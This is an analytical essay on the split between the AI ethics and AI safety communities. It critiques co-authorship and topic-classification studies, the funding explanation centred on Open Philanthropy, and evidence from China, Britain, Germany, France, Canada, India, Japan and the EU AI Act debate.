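# Why AI ethics and AI safety split: laboratory location and Anglophone culture against the funding explanation

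## The split between AI ethics and AI safety, and the claim that donors caused it

AI ethics and AI safety are two fields of research and advocacy concerned with the harm that artificial intelligence can do. In the United States and Britain, their members have often worked apart and have sometimes attacked each other in public. A quarrel in the spring of 2023 drew wide attention to the division. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works against risks from advanced AI, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Its signatories feared that machines would flood the news with propaganda, take over people's jobs and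 eventually escape human control. More than 31,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) published a reply on 31 March, three days after the letter became public. It was written by the researchers who wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models that the letter had cited in support. They held companies responsible for harm that AI was already doing, and listed exploited workers, stolen data, a surge of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They called the risks in the letter hypothetical, the product of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism". (Longtermism is, loosely, the view that a person in the far future should count morally as much as a person alive today.) Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of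 the 2021 paper, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, published the same day, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that short-term and long-term risks both deserved serious attention.

The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. Both wanted watermarks that identify synthetic media, which the critics had proposed in 2021, and both objected to leaving the decisions to unelected technology executives. They differed over what to worry about first, and that difference defines the two camps. Researchers and advocates in the AI ethics camp worry first about the present harms of AI, such as discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions, while those in the AI safety camp worry first about catastrophic outcomes, such as losing control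 of advanced AI.

Many in the safety camp have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and whose donors have funded much of AI safety. They often speak of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, note that the ethics camp uses "existential" more broadly, for threats to the existence of particular people or communities.

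There is no agreed explanation for why people who distrust the same companies divided in this way. One explanation is that two sets of donors built two separate fields. Others attribute the split to the location of the leading AI companies' offices, an online community devoted to reasoning and to risks from AI, the American civil-rights tradition, or the English language and its press. The split has several parts that may have different causes, so each explanation has to be tested against each part.

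### Agendas, networks and hostility

The camps have separate agendas and study different problems in different vocabularies. They also have separate networks, and members of one seldom write, work or meet with members of the other. Members of one camp are sometimes openly hostile to the other, publicly treating it as mistaken, harmful or a distraction.

Separate research agendas, lack of contact and hostility can each exist without the others. Dentists and heart surgeons have separate agendas and rarely publish together, but they aren't hostile to each other. Two schools of economists can work on the same corridor, publish in the same journals and still loathe each other. So a cause of one part of the split may leave the other parts unchanged. A donor who pays only for research on loss of control will narrow what her grantees study. Whether they also lose touch with people who study hiring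 algorithms depends on where they work and which conferences they attend. Whether they insult those people depends on something else, perhaps competition for the same headlines.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, draw a similar distinction when they sort relations between the camps into four modes. In radical confrontation, members of one camp try to discredit the other. In disengagement, they avoid the subject, often in the name of neutrality. In compartmentalised coexistence, both camps attend the same conference or standards meeting and divide up the work, with one taking fairness and the other alignment, but don't discuss how the pieces fit. In critical bridging, they set out their disagreements and look for problems to work on together. Only radical confrontation involves open hostility, but disengagement and coexistence can still keep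 agendas and networks apart for years.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also supply the best evidence on agendas. They collected 1,770 ethics papers, all those published since 2018 at the two main ethics conferences, and 1,780 safety papers. Safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took most of the safety papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and of individual researchers. One of the pair then used the titles and abstracts to assign each paper up to three categories from a list of risks and remedies.

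The two camps' vocabularies differ much as the 2023 quarrel would suggest. Words about racial disparity, injustice and facial recognition distinguish the ethics papers, and words about catastrophe, software bugs and backdoor attacks distinguish the safety papers. Ethics researchers often involve affected people in the design of a system, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which ethics researchers had not taken up. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven kinds of risk that both camps study, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The camps often study these shared problems for different purposes. Ethics researchers tend to want an explanation of a model's decision so that someone can be held to account after a failure, while safety researchers want it in order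 to prevent the failure.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into two groups by conference and institution before comparing them, and they say they assumed a binary distinction to keep the work tractable. Their results therefore show how much the two groups differ, but cannot establish whether the field is really divided in two.

### How far apart the networks are

The main evidence on networks comes from Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They started from 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". They then used a language model to discard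 papers mainly about other subjects, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Each paper's label came from the share of its safety and ethics term matches that were safety terms. A paper with only safety terms scores 1 and counts as pure safety, while one with only ethics terms scores 0 and counts as pure ethics. Any score in between counts as mixed, such as the 0.75 for a paper with three safety matches and one ethics match. Authors were labelled in the same way, using the combined matches from all their papers.

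Roytburg and Miller then looked at the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection and found that 83.1% of the ties between co-authors were between members of the same camp. With two camps of roughly equal weight, random pairing would put about half of the ties within a camp. They also compared the result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels or rewired the ties, and these randomized networks did not reproduce it.

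In Roytburg and Miller's own table of 4,564 authors, however, 27.0% were pure safety, 22.0% were pure ethics and 51.0% were mixed. By this measure, a narrow majority of the people who publish repeatedly in the area have used the vocabulary of both camps. A pure safety author cannot share a paper with a pure ethics author, since the paper would have to score both 1 and 0, so any tie between the camps must involve a mixed author. Roytburg and Miller seem to have placed each mixed author in the camp whose terms he or she used more. The published percentages fit that reading: 73.5% of safety authors' ties stay within safety, and 68.2% of ethics authors' ties stay within ethics. For every tie that crosses between the camps, there are therefore 2.774 inside safety and 2.145 inside ethics, which means that 4.919 out of every 5.919 ties, or 83.1%, stay within a camp.

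If so, the headline figure describes people who lean towards one side, many of whom have worked on both. The figure is also somewhat too high because of how the labels are assigned. Two co-authors share at least one paper, and its terms count towards both of their labels, so they will tend to be labelled alike whatever their wider interests.

The 51% figure is also flawed, but in the opposite direction. The ethics list includes "misinformation" and "copyright", and one passing use of either can get a safety engineer counted as a mixed author. This becomes more likely the more she publishes. Among individual papers, where the effect can't accumulate, only 9.5% were mixed. The safety list is also broad. It includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability", so the study's safety authors probably include many engineers who have never thought much about extinction. A fair reading is that there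 are two dense clusters with many people in the overlap.

Roytburg and Miller add in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the camps, but their results table ranks authors, not papers. In that table, the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety author to an ethics author. Roytburg and Miller take this to mean that the connection between the camps is fragile because it depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore reflects the general pattern of co-authorship at these conferences, where a few prolific people connect everyone else.

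Their count of reachable pairs is more informative. Within five co-author links, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with the 21.5% expected if labels were assigned at random. The gap is real but modest. Only 15.0% of pairs within ethics could reach each other in five links, compared with 23.6% within safety, so ethics researchers were, on average, no farther from safety researchers than from one another. At least in these conferences, the ethics camp was a loose collection of groups while the safety camp was closer to a single community, and an explanation that treats the two camps as alike will miss this difference.

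### The quarrel and the charge of a false binary

Hostility is harder to count, but Bristow and colleagues gathered each side's complaints from newspapers, blogs and social media. Critics from the ethics side object that safety researchers come from a narrow set of elite universities, attach probabilities to catastrophes without evidence, care too little about harms to minorities, and divert money and attention from people who suffer now. Safety researchers object that their critics dismiss the risk of uncontrollable AI with words such as "fearmongering" instead of arguing against it. Bristow and colleagues withheld some references to protect individuals and did not name the people who had advised them because the topic is sensitive. These precautions are some evidence that the hostility has consequences for the people involved.

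The timing supports the view that the parts of the split can change independently. Bristow and colleagues wrote in September 2024 that the conflict had sharpened over the previous eighteen months, though the tensions were several years older. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two camps' texts grew more alike over the same years, mainly because safety papers moved towards the language of ethics papers. They caution that AI writing tools may have made all scientific prose more uniform. Even so, the camps' agendas do not appear to have diverged as the conflict sharpened.

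Bristow and colleagues, however, mainly want to deny that there are two camps in any strict sense. They describe the stereotypes of each side to dispute them. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether openly published models are dangerous, and whether companies profit from talk of extinction, among other things, and a person's view on one question does not determine their views on the others. There are also more than two groups, including security professionals, open-source developers and accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. They think the press and social media exaggerate the conflict, and that people who often hear they must belong to one side may start to behave as if they did.

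Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut is a good example of what they mean. The 2023 letter cited her work, which argued that present-day AI could affect decisions about nuclear war and climate change, but she criticised the letter to Reuters. She shares the safety camp's concern with catastrophe and the ethics camp's concern with systems already in use.

The objection is a sound warning about individuals, and the large share of mixed authors supports it. It has less force against asking what caused the split. A country can have millions of moderate voters and still have two parties whose members rarely mix. Bristow and colleagues themselves name real differences between the groups: how likely they think AI is to escape control, whether they lean towards maximising total welfare or protecting the worst off, and which academic disciplines they come from. There is still a tendency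 to explain, along with the readiness of newspapers and activists to treat it as a clean division.

### How donors could have caused the split

The funding explanation is the claim that the split exists because different donors paid for the two camps. Spelled out, it has five steps.

1. Donors with different aims begin to pay for work on AI.
2. Each set of donors founds or enlarges organisations that share its aims.
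3. Those organisations train and hire young people, whose next job depends on the same donors.
4. The organisations and their staff set up their own workshops, forums and conferences.
5. Researchers meet and write with the people they see at these venues. The vocabularies drift, and each camp comes to know the other mainly through the press and social media.

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, document most of this chain on the safety side. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, began a programme on AI risk in 2016 and had granted the field $330 million by 2023. The money paid for fellowships, internships, conferences, independent researchers and new organisations. One training programme, SERI MATS, pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for six months. Funders also backed online forums where researchers share their work without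 formal peer review. Someone could therefore enter the field, learn its methods, publish and find a job almost entirely within a community that one foundation supported.

The sums have since grown. The foundation, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, directed more than $1 billion across all its causes that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). About a third, $351 million, went to technical AI safety, security and what the foundation calls fieldbuilding, and *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it was on course to commit over $1 billion to this work in 2026. A member of its staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that most of the money available for the field depends on a tiny number of advisers, who vet projects and create new ones by recruiting founders. The post is a job advertisement, so the writer had reason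 to stress the shortage of advisers. If the description is roughly right, though, a handful of people have a large say in who works on AI safety.

The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter, also fits the pattern. Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, as Campos and Schiff record, and Reuters described his foundation as a major donor at the time of the letter. Tegmark said that Musk had no part in drafting it. This hardly matters for the funding explanation, which requires only that donors keep one set of people employed and in contact with each other.

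The ethics camp relies instead on universities, general-purpose American foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, and technology companies with their own ethics teams. Mitchell, for example, oversaw ethical AI research at Google before she moved to the AI company Hugging Face. The foundations fund AI alongside many other subjects, including labour, journalism and civil rights. The camp's total income is therefore hard to add up, and any comparison with Coefficient Giving is uncertain. Bristow and colleagues report the ethics camp's complaint that the money is lopsided, but they give no figures and note that some on the safety side dispute it. Having many separate funders would at least be consistent with the loose co-author network that Roytburg and Miller found among ethics researchers. The funding explanation does not depend on unequal budgets, because two equally rich sets of donors could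 also separate two fields.

Neither bibliometric study tests whether donors caused the split. Roytburg and Miller say separate funding streams help sustain the divide, but they collected no data on grants. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh exclude private funding and the sociology of the two communities from their analysis, though they allow that such factors "may be the primary drivers of radical confrontation". The claim therefore rests on a plausible mechanism and well-documented spending by one side.

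### What the funding explanation predicts

If donors caused the split, the networks should have split after separate donors began funding the camps on a large scale, and moved further apart as the funding grew. The camps should also have been harder to tell apart before Open Philanthropy began its programme in 2016. Roytburg and Miller's data start in 2020, too late to test this.

If donors caused the split, it should also vary between countries according to who funds the work. Two camps should appear where both sets of donors spend heavily, and only one where a single set does. Where a national research council pays for nearly all the work, people who study discrimination and people who study loss of control should form one field, applying to the same panels and attending the same meetings. Within a country, professors on university salaries should publish work spanning both fields more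 often than researchers who depend on grants from one camp's donors. Where one company pays for both kinds of work, its two teams should publish together more often than ethics and safety researchers outside the company do.

These predictions are strongest for networks, because jobs and venues directly affect who meets whom. The direction of cause is less clear for agendas, because donors choose topics but researchers also seek out donors who already like their topics.

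The funding explanation accounts least well for the hostility between the two camps. Groups with separate donors do not compete for the same grants, so separate funding should, if anything, reduce conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the conflict as a struggle over scarce resources, including public attention as well as funding, and the critics at DAIR complained in 2023 about the letter's favourable press coverage. Donors could intensify such a struggle if one camp came to believe that the other was buying influence in newspapers and ministries. But the newspapers and ministries would then be part of the cause, and funding alone would not explain the hostility.

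### Telling a cause from its companions

Even if every donor funded only one camp, donors may not have caused the split. For example, philosophers and lawyers at one university might both study AI but never write together, and rely on grants from different donors. The donors may have driven them apart, or the two departments may never have had anything to do with each other and may simply know different donors. In the second case, department is a confounder, a third factor that causes both the difference in funding and the separation. The two groups would then remain just as separate if they shared a donor.

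The donors could instead be a mediator, a factor through which an earlier cause has its effect. In that case, the departments attract different donors, who pay for separate buildings, which keep the groups apart. A common donor paying for one building would have brought the groups together, even though the chain began with the departments. Pooling the grants would therefore end the split if the donors are a mediator, but not if the department is a confounder, a factor that separately causes both the difference in funding and the split.

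Departments and donors divide the people at this university along the same line, so watching it for longer would not show which explanation is true. A second university, where the philosophers and the lawyers share a grant and a building, would be more useful. The two groups there should write together if the money matters, but not if only the departments do. For the split between AI ethics and AI safety, a comparable test case is a country or period in which two explanations predict different outcomes.

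The United States and Britain are poor places to test what caused the split. Both have donors to both fields, leading AI companies, an active online community concerned with AI risk and an English-language press, so a split there is consistent with most of the proposed explanations. Countries where some of these conditions are present and others are missing are more useful for telling the explanations apart.

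## How far the split exists outside the United States and Britain

Other countries can serve as test cases only once it is clear whether they have the split. No known study measures it in the same way across several countries. Roytburg and Miller give no figures by country in their analysis of co-author ties. Someone could repeat their method for each country, since conference papers usually state where the authors work, but the result would over-represent people who publish in English. All 216 of their search terms are English, and so are nearly all the papers at the twelve conferences they studied. For example, a lawyer who writes about algorithmic discrimination in a Chinese law journal would not appear.

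O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) give a more global picture in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 replies. Respondents reported working in 92 countries, most often the United States (25%), Britain (11%) and China (8%). When asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3% wrote about existential risk and 4.0% about alignment or control. The ethics camp's best-known subjects were about as rare, with 4.5% for bias and 4.0% for privacy, although that camp could also claim some of the answers on misinformation, inequality and concentrated power. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%.

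Judged by their first worry, most AI researchers belong to neither camp, and the split is among specialists and advocates. A country may have thousands of AI researchers and still have too few specialists or advocates to form camps. O'Donovan and colleagues also found no substantial difference between researchers in Britain and the rest on the main issues. This is weak evidence against the idea that ordinary AI researchers in Britain see the risks in an unusual way, because the questionnaire was in English and only about 4% of the people invited were included in the analysis.

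Any grading of countries is therefore a matter of judgement. No country's grade merits high confidence, which would require a count of papers, people or ties that compares countries directly. Moderate confidence is reasonable where several independent sources agree, and confidence is low where the judgement rests on a few examples.

### China: one word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose one or print both, as the newsletter ChinAI, which translates Chinese writing on AI, often does. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* introduces a document from CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry. The document's four authors work for CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security.

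The Chinese word *anquan* covers a wide range of failures. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a Chinese reasoning model whose rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it. It also describes a finding from Peking University that a question about the distance between two paths in a tree could send the model DeepSeek-R1 into reasoning it couldn't stop. An American reader might file the first under content moderation and the second under software reliability. In Chinese, both are *anquan* problems, as are data leaks, cyberattacks and the loss of control over an advanced system. Knowing that someone works on AI *anquan* therefore gives little indication of which camp they would join in California.

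Official Chinese documents also combine the two agendas. Much of what English readers know about them comes from *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter by Concordia AI, an independent Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance. The newsletter reported that when China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, a new article on AI promised better ethics guidelines together with stronger risk monitoring and safety oversight. It also reported that TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, listed both the safety of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and the protection of personal information among its priorities for 2026. Another issue, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, covers child protection, threats from agents and ethics review in a single briefing.

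The habit of treating AI ethics and safety together predates the quarrel of 2023. In its 2019 Beijing AI Principles, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence called for fairness and privacy, and also for research on the risks of superintelligence.

Covering two subjects in one document does not make them equally important. A Chinese state-affiliated think tank accepted that humans might lose control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. But AI Safety in China noted that the think tank ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. Official attitudes may be changing, as Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology.

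Chinese researchers may also be less drawn to the safety camp's central scenario, an intelligence explosion, which is a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI systems. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a set of interviews, a professor from China recalled that people on the social network Weibo thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and described Chinese companies as interested in applications and profit. The interviewers call their international comparison speculative because so few of the people they spoke to could describe other countries.

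The evidence on networks consists of people who appear in both ethics and safety circles. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a working group at TC260 whose vice-chairs come from cybersecurity bodies, CAICT and an institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At its first meeting, he asked the group to anticipate frontier risks. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast from the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institution, host Wendell Wallach said he had long known Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, from both ethics and safety forums in China and elsewhere. Concordia AI's 2026 Shanghai forum brought together Yoshua Bengio and Alondra Nelson, an American sociologist who led the White House's work on an "AI Bill of Rights".

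These are meetings of prominent people, and nobody seems to have counted who writes papers with whom. Concordia AI also has reasons to stress common ground. Its staff went on Wallach's podcast partly to answer the claim that China does not care about AI risks, and Tse was an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British institute close to the safety camp. A Chinese organisation focused on present harms might describe China quite differently.

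### Missing hostility in a country that limits dispute

China has no visible quarrel between an ethics camp and a safety camp. The two may get along, but it is also quite possible that the state prevents them from arguing in public.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that follows the Chinese Communist Party's control of information, cautions against assuming that AI "safety" means the same thing in China as in the West. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which the English version translated as "safety and security". Some Western analysts thought the signatories shared their worries about catastrophic risk. But in March 2025 China's internet regulator published standards listing 31 safety risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. The standards require developers to keep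 a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. Ten of the seventeen signatories had contributed to the standards, so they knew what the regulator meant by *anquan*.

Colville also read sample questions that one of the drafting bodies had helped write. The questions treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power and academic research as possible extremism. He then asked Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The answers from Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models listed no programmes and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities.

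The American ethics camp grew up around complaints about surveillance and discrimination. If a Chinese researcher made the same complaints about the treatment of Uyghurs, they would fall under the regulator's first category of risk. Censorship therefore hides disagreement and also removes much of what an ethics camp would have said, which leaves less reason for a separate camp. Official committees may also make separate networks less likely, because a researcher who wants influence has to sit on them whoever the other members are.

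The lack of hostility is therefore weak evidence either way, since one would expect it whether or not Chinese researchers agreed. A study of Chinese-speaking researchers in Singapore or Taiwan, who work beyond the regulator's reach, would be stronger evidence, but none has been found.

### What 1,442 articles on AI ethics can show

*Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (Jiang, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, comes closest to a count of agendas across regions. Jiang collected articles on AI ethics published between 2015 and 2024: 844 by researchers at Chinese institutions, from China's main academic database, and 598 in English by researchers in the European Union. Jiang then used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to classify whether each article discussed each of 13 issues, along with various remedies and participants.

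Privacy and human autonomy were common concerns in both Chinese and European articles. Chinese articles more often discussed security and "uncontrollability", which Jiang defines as AI behaviour beyond human understanding or control. European articles more often discussed transparency, fairness and inclusivity. Chinese authors paid more attention to fairness, privacy and transparency after 2019, and those in the natural sciences and engineering wrote more about severe harms. European authors wrote less about uncontrollability over time.

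If these results hold, Chinese scholars discuss a good part of the safety camp's agenda under the heading of ethics. This fits the official documents and is better evidence than they are, because the articles show what scholars chose to write about. But the measurement has three weaknesses.

First, the model made many errors. Jiang labelled 78 articles by hand and scored the model by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when the model misses a topic or reports one that isn't there. About 73% of the scores passed Jiang's threshold of 0.65. The lowest average, 0.38, came from Chinese social-science articles published since 2020. Only 174 articles in the whole collection predate 2020, so at least 531 of the 844 Chinese articles belong to that group.

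Second, Jiang's correction fixes few of these errors. It counts each "yes" as 1, multiplies it by the share of correct answers for that topic and group, and keeps the "yes" if the product is at least 0.5. Where the model is right at least half the time, the correction therefore keeps every "yes", including the false ones. Jiang noticed that the model tended to report topics too readily, but the correction leaves most of the excess reports in place.

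The third weakness is that the English topic list includes "Security", while the Chinese list includes *anquanxing* (安全性), which can also mean safety. The broader term will match more articles, which may explain some of China's lead on security. Jiang attributes that lead to Confucian concern for social stability, which may also contribute. The result for uncontrollability matters more for the split, and it doesn't have this problem because the Chinese and English terms match closely.

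Even a perfect classifier would have missed some relevant papers, because Jiang searched for articles on AI ethics, and a European paper on loss of control might never use the word "ethics". A low count for uncontrollability in Europe could therefore mean that Europeans neglect the subject, or that those who study it publish under another name, as we would expect if the agendas were separate. The thesis supports a moderately confident judgement that the agendas overlap in China, but it cannot show that they overlap more there than in Europe, and it has no data on networks or hostility.

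### Britain, France, Germany and Canada in one consultation

The closest to a common measure for Western countries is Shaping AI, a research project on public disputes about AI in Britain, France, Germany and Canada. *A tale of two controversies* (Poletti, Marres and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's online consultation, which ran between 2021 and 2023. Experts on AI and society in the four countries were asked to name the most important controversies of the decade from 2012 to 2022, including any that others might have overlooked. An expert could be anyone with experience of the issue who was willing to debate it seriously.

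The answers fell into two types. Some described what Poletti and colleagues call "AI frictions", which are problems that arise from using a particular system, such as image recognition or a recommendation algorithm, in a particular setting. Others were about generative AI, mainly ChatGPT. Respondents linked frictions strongly to specific topics, and generative AI weakly to a great many. Poletti and colleagues conclude that public debate about AI went from deep to wide as generative AI arrived.

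A friction is usually between the people whom a system affects and the organisation that uses it, so it gives researchers who distrust AI little cause to attack each other. Many of the answers did not even fit the usual sociological idea of a controversy, in which experts disagree in public. The wide disputes over generative AI leave more room for the camps to quarrel, because ChatGPT can stand for discrimination, lost jobs or human extinction, and each group can insist that its own subject is the real issue. That would explain why the hostility grew in 2023 in countries whose researchers had studied AI's harms for years, though Poletti and colleagues did not test this explanation.

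The British respondents answered first, in the autumn of 2021. Shaping AI's *Shifting AI controversies* (2023) reports that facial recognition was a leading concern, along with corporate research culture and bias in data and machines. Respondents also named worker exploitation, the use of data without consent and the lack of transparency. The team did not list human extinction among the problems. In March 2023 about 35 British experts met in London to discuss five of the controversies, including whether machine learning could lead to artificial general intelligence. Even there, the discussion turned to companies' use of personal data and to lagging regulators.

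Britain had a well-established safety camp before 2023, with institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, but little of its agenda shows up in the consultation. The project invited people from the "AI and society" community, which is close to the ethics camp by origin and interest. The gap therefore suggests that the camps had separate networks, rather than that existential risk hardly mattered in Britain. It also suggests that a survey of one camp can't measure the split.

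The same problem applies to the other three countries, and the timing of the answers adds another. The whole consultation lasted until 2023, so at least some answers from outside Britain came later than the British ones, perhaps after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A difference between German and British answers, for example, could therefore be due to the different dates. In their summary, Poletti and colleagues describe the four countries together and report no national differences.

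The project's researchers were not neutral in the quarrel either. Their 2023 report contrasts a decade of expert debate with the "relatively narrow range of industry voices" behind the pause letter. *Shaping 21st Century AI. Controversies and Closure in Media, Policy, and Research*, the final report on the German part, published by the German Research Foundation, warns that technology companies now use the language of controversy for their own ends and may marginalize critics further. The ethics camp in the United States makes the same complaint. Scholars in Britain and Germany were repeating it by 2023 or soon after, which is some evidence that the hostility, at least in a polite form, had reached academics in both countries.

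The British government also changed its approach to AI. In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) finds that it did so in response to a perceived crisis and to talk of a threat to humanity. There appears to be no comparable study of the German or Canadian government.

### Germany and Canada taken separately

The safety camp appears smaller in Germany than in Britain. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewees familiar with Germany and Britain reported doubts about an intelligence explosion, and one doctoral student contrasted these doubts with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset". Britain has a strong safety camp despite such doubts, so general scepticism among researchers does not rule one out.

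Surveys of public attitudes add little evidence about the split, mainly because people can worry equally about two things even when the specialists who study them never speak to each other. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compares how people in Germany and China rate statements about AI. Chinese participants gave a risk score of 40% both to AI that supervises private life, a typical worry of the ethics camp, and to AI that surpasses human intelligence, a typical worry of the safety camp. German participants gave supervision of private life a score of 72.7%. All the Chinese respondents chose the maximum score for misuse by criminals, which would be surprising in a large sample.

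Canada is interesting because of Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal and helped launch the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence in 2018. The declaration is an ethics document that covers privacy, fairness and democratic participation. Five years later he signed the pause letter, and he has since chaired the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries. His career shows that the Canadian ethics and safety networks have been in contact. But he is unusually prominent, and may have been able to move between the camps more easily than a junior researcher could.

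### People in France who work on both agendas

A small group in France sees little sense in choosing between concern about AI's present harms and concern about loss of control. Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician who runs the YouTube channel Science4All, and El-Mahdi El Mhamdi, a computer scientist at École polytechnique, published the book *Le Fabuleux Chantier* in 2019. They argue that YouTube's recommendation algorithm already poses the problem of alignment, which is making AI pursue what people want. The algorithm selects videos to recommend to billions of people and can unintentionally spread hatred or false medical advice. They therefore see it as both a present harm and a powerful AI that nobody properly controls.

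Hoang also co-founded Tournesol, a non-profit platform that tries out a remedy. Volunteers compare pairs of videos and say which should be recommended more. Tournesol combines their judgements by methods that should keep a small group of dishonest users from swinging the result. The project requires both the mathematics of safety research and a theory of democratic choice that ethics researchers would recognise. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, a 2022 paper by Hoang, El Mhamdi and several colleagues, uses "safety" for problems such as poisoned training data and leaks of private information.

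The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit founded in 2024, started on the safety side and works mainly on catastrophic risks. In September 2025, however, it helped to organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for international limits on AI that mentions engineered pandemics in the same sentence as disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations. The organisers may have combined these risks out of conviction, or because they needed signatures from many countries and professions.

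A few researchers who bridge AI ethics and AI safety do not make the field in France unified, because the English-language literature has such people too. Roytburg and Miller found that about half of the authors who publish repeatedly on these subjects had used the vocabulary of both camps. France would be different only if such people formed a larger share of its researchers or held more of the central positions, and nobody appears to have counted them. Research agendas in France overlap in places, but it is uncertain how far the networks do.

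### India, Japan and countries with too little evidence

In India and Japan, too, official bodies with "safety" in their names do work that Americans would call ethics. India's government announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other partners. The government had already chosen projects on bias, privacy, explainable AI and algorithm auditing for its programme on safe and trusted AI. Japan set up an AI Safety Institute in February 2024. The institute's guide to evaluating AI safety, from the same year, lists fairness, privacy and transparency among the elements of safety.

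This resembles the Chinese pattern, but India and Japan have no comparable limits on public dispute, so they are better places to look for hostility, though nobody seems to have done so. Governments also created both institutes, following the British and American ones, and a ministry's list of projects is weak evidence of how researchers choose their colleagues. The official evidence supports at most low confidence for agendas and no grade for networks or hostility.

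There is even less evidence for Latin America and Africa. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had 714 respondents in 47 low- and middle-income countries, but 60% of the respondents were in China or India, which leaves an average of about six in each of the other 45 countries. Brazil and Kenya both have active critics of AI companies, but neither country has a count of papers or a study of researchers' contacts that would support a grade.

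### Home-grown and imported splits

If researchers in Brussels take up positions for and against "AI safety", their split may be home-grown, meaning that they divided over local systems, jobs and conferences and would have done so without the American quarrel. It may also be imported, with foreign organisations supplying both sides with their arguments, documents and staff. The difference matters for any explanation by country, because an imported split is better evidence of the reach of American and British institutions than of conditions in the country where it appears.

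Two controversies from the British workshop of 2023 show that disputes within the ethics camp's own subjects can come from the United States or begin in Britain. One concerned COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Although the case was narrowly American, policymakers in France and Britain followed it closely. The other began in Britain, over an agreement that gave the company DeepMind patient data from the National Health Service.

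The dispute over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, in the EU's AI Act shows how hard it can be to separate AI ethics from AI safety. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI mainly by its use, so it largely left out models without a fixed use. The Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter set off the quarrel of 2023, lobbied to have such models included. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a New York organisation in the ethics camp, called for the same thing in a statement with more than 50 signatories, including Timnit Gebru, the founder of DAIR. They argued that general-purpose models already cause harm.

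Both American camps had thus brought their arguments to Brussels, and both wanted the law to cover the models. The main resistance came from the governments of France, Germany and Italy, which in November 2023 opposed binding rules for the largest models and proposed self-regulation instead. France and Germany each had a young AI developer to protect at the time. The central conflict of 2023 was therefore between regulation and industrial policy, although the headlines were about extinction and present harms.

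Imported language still had influence. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission, quoted an American statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The final law places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and its preamble lists discrimination, threats to democracy, self-replicating models and loss of control as examples of such risk. As in China, legislators included all of these concerns without ranking them.

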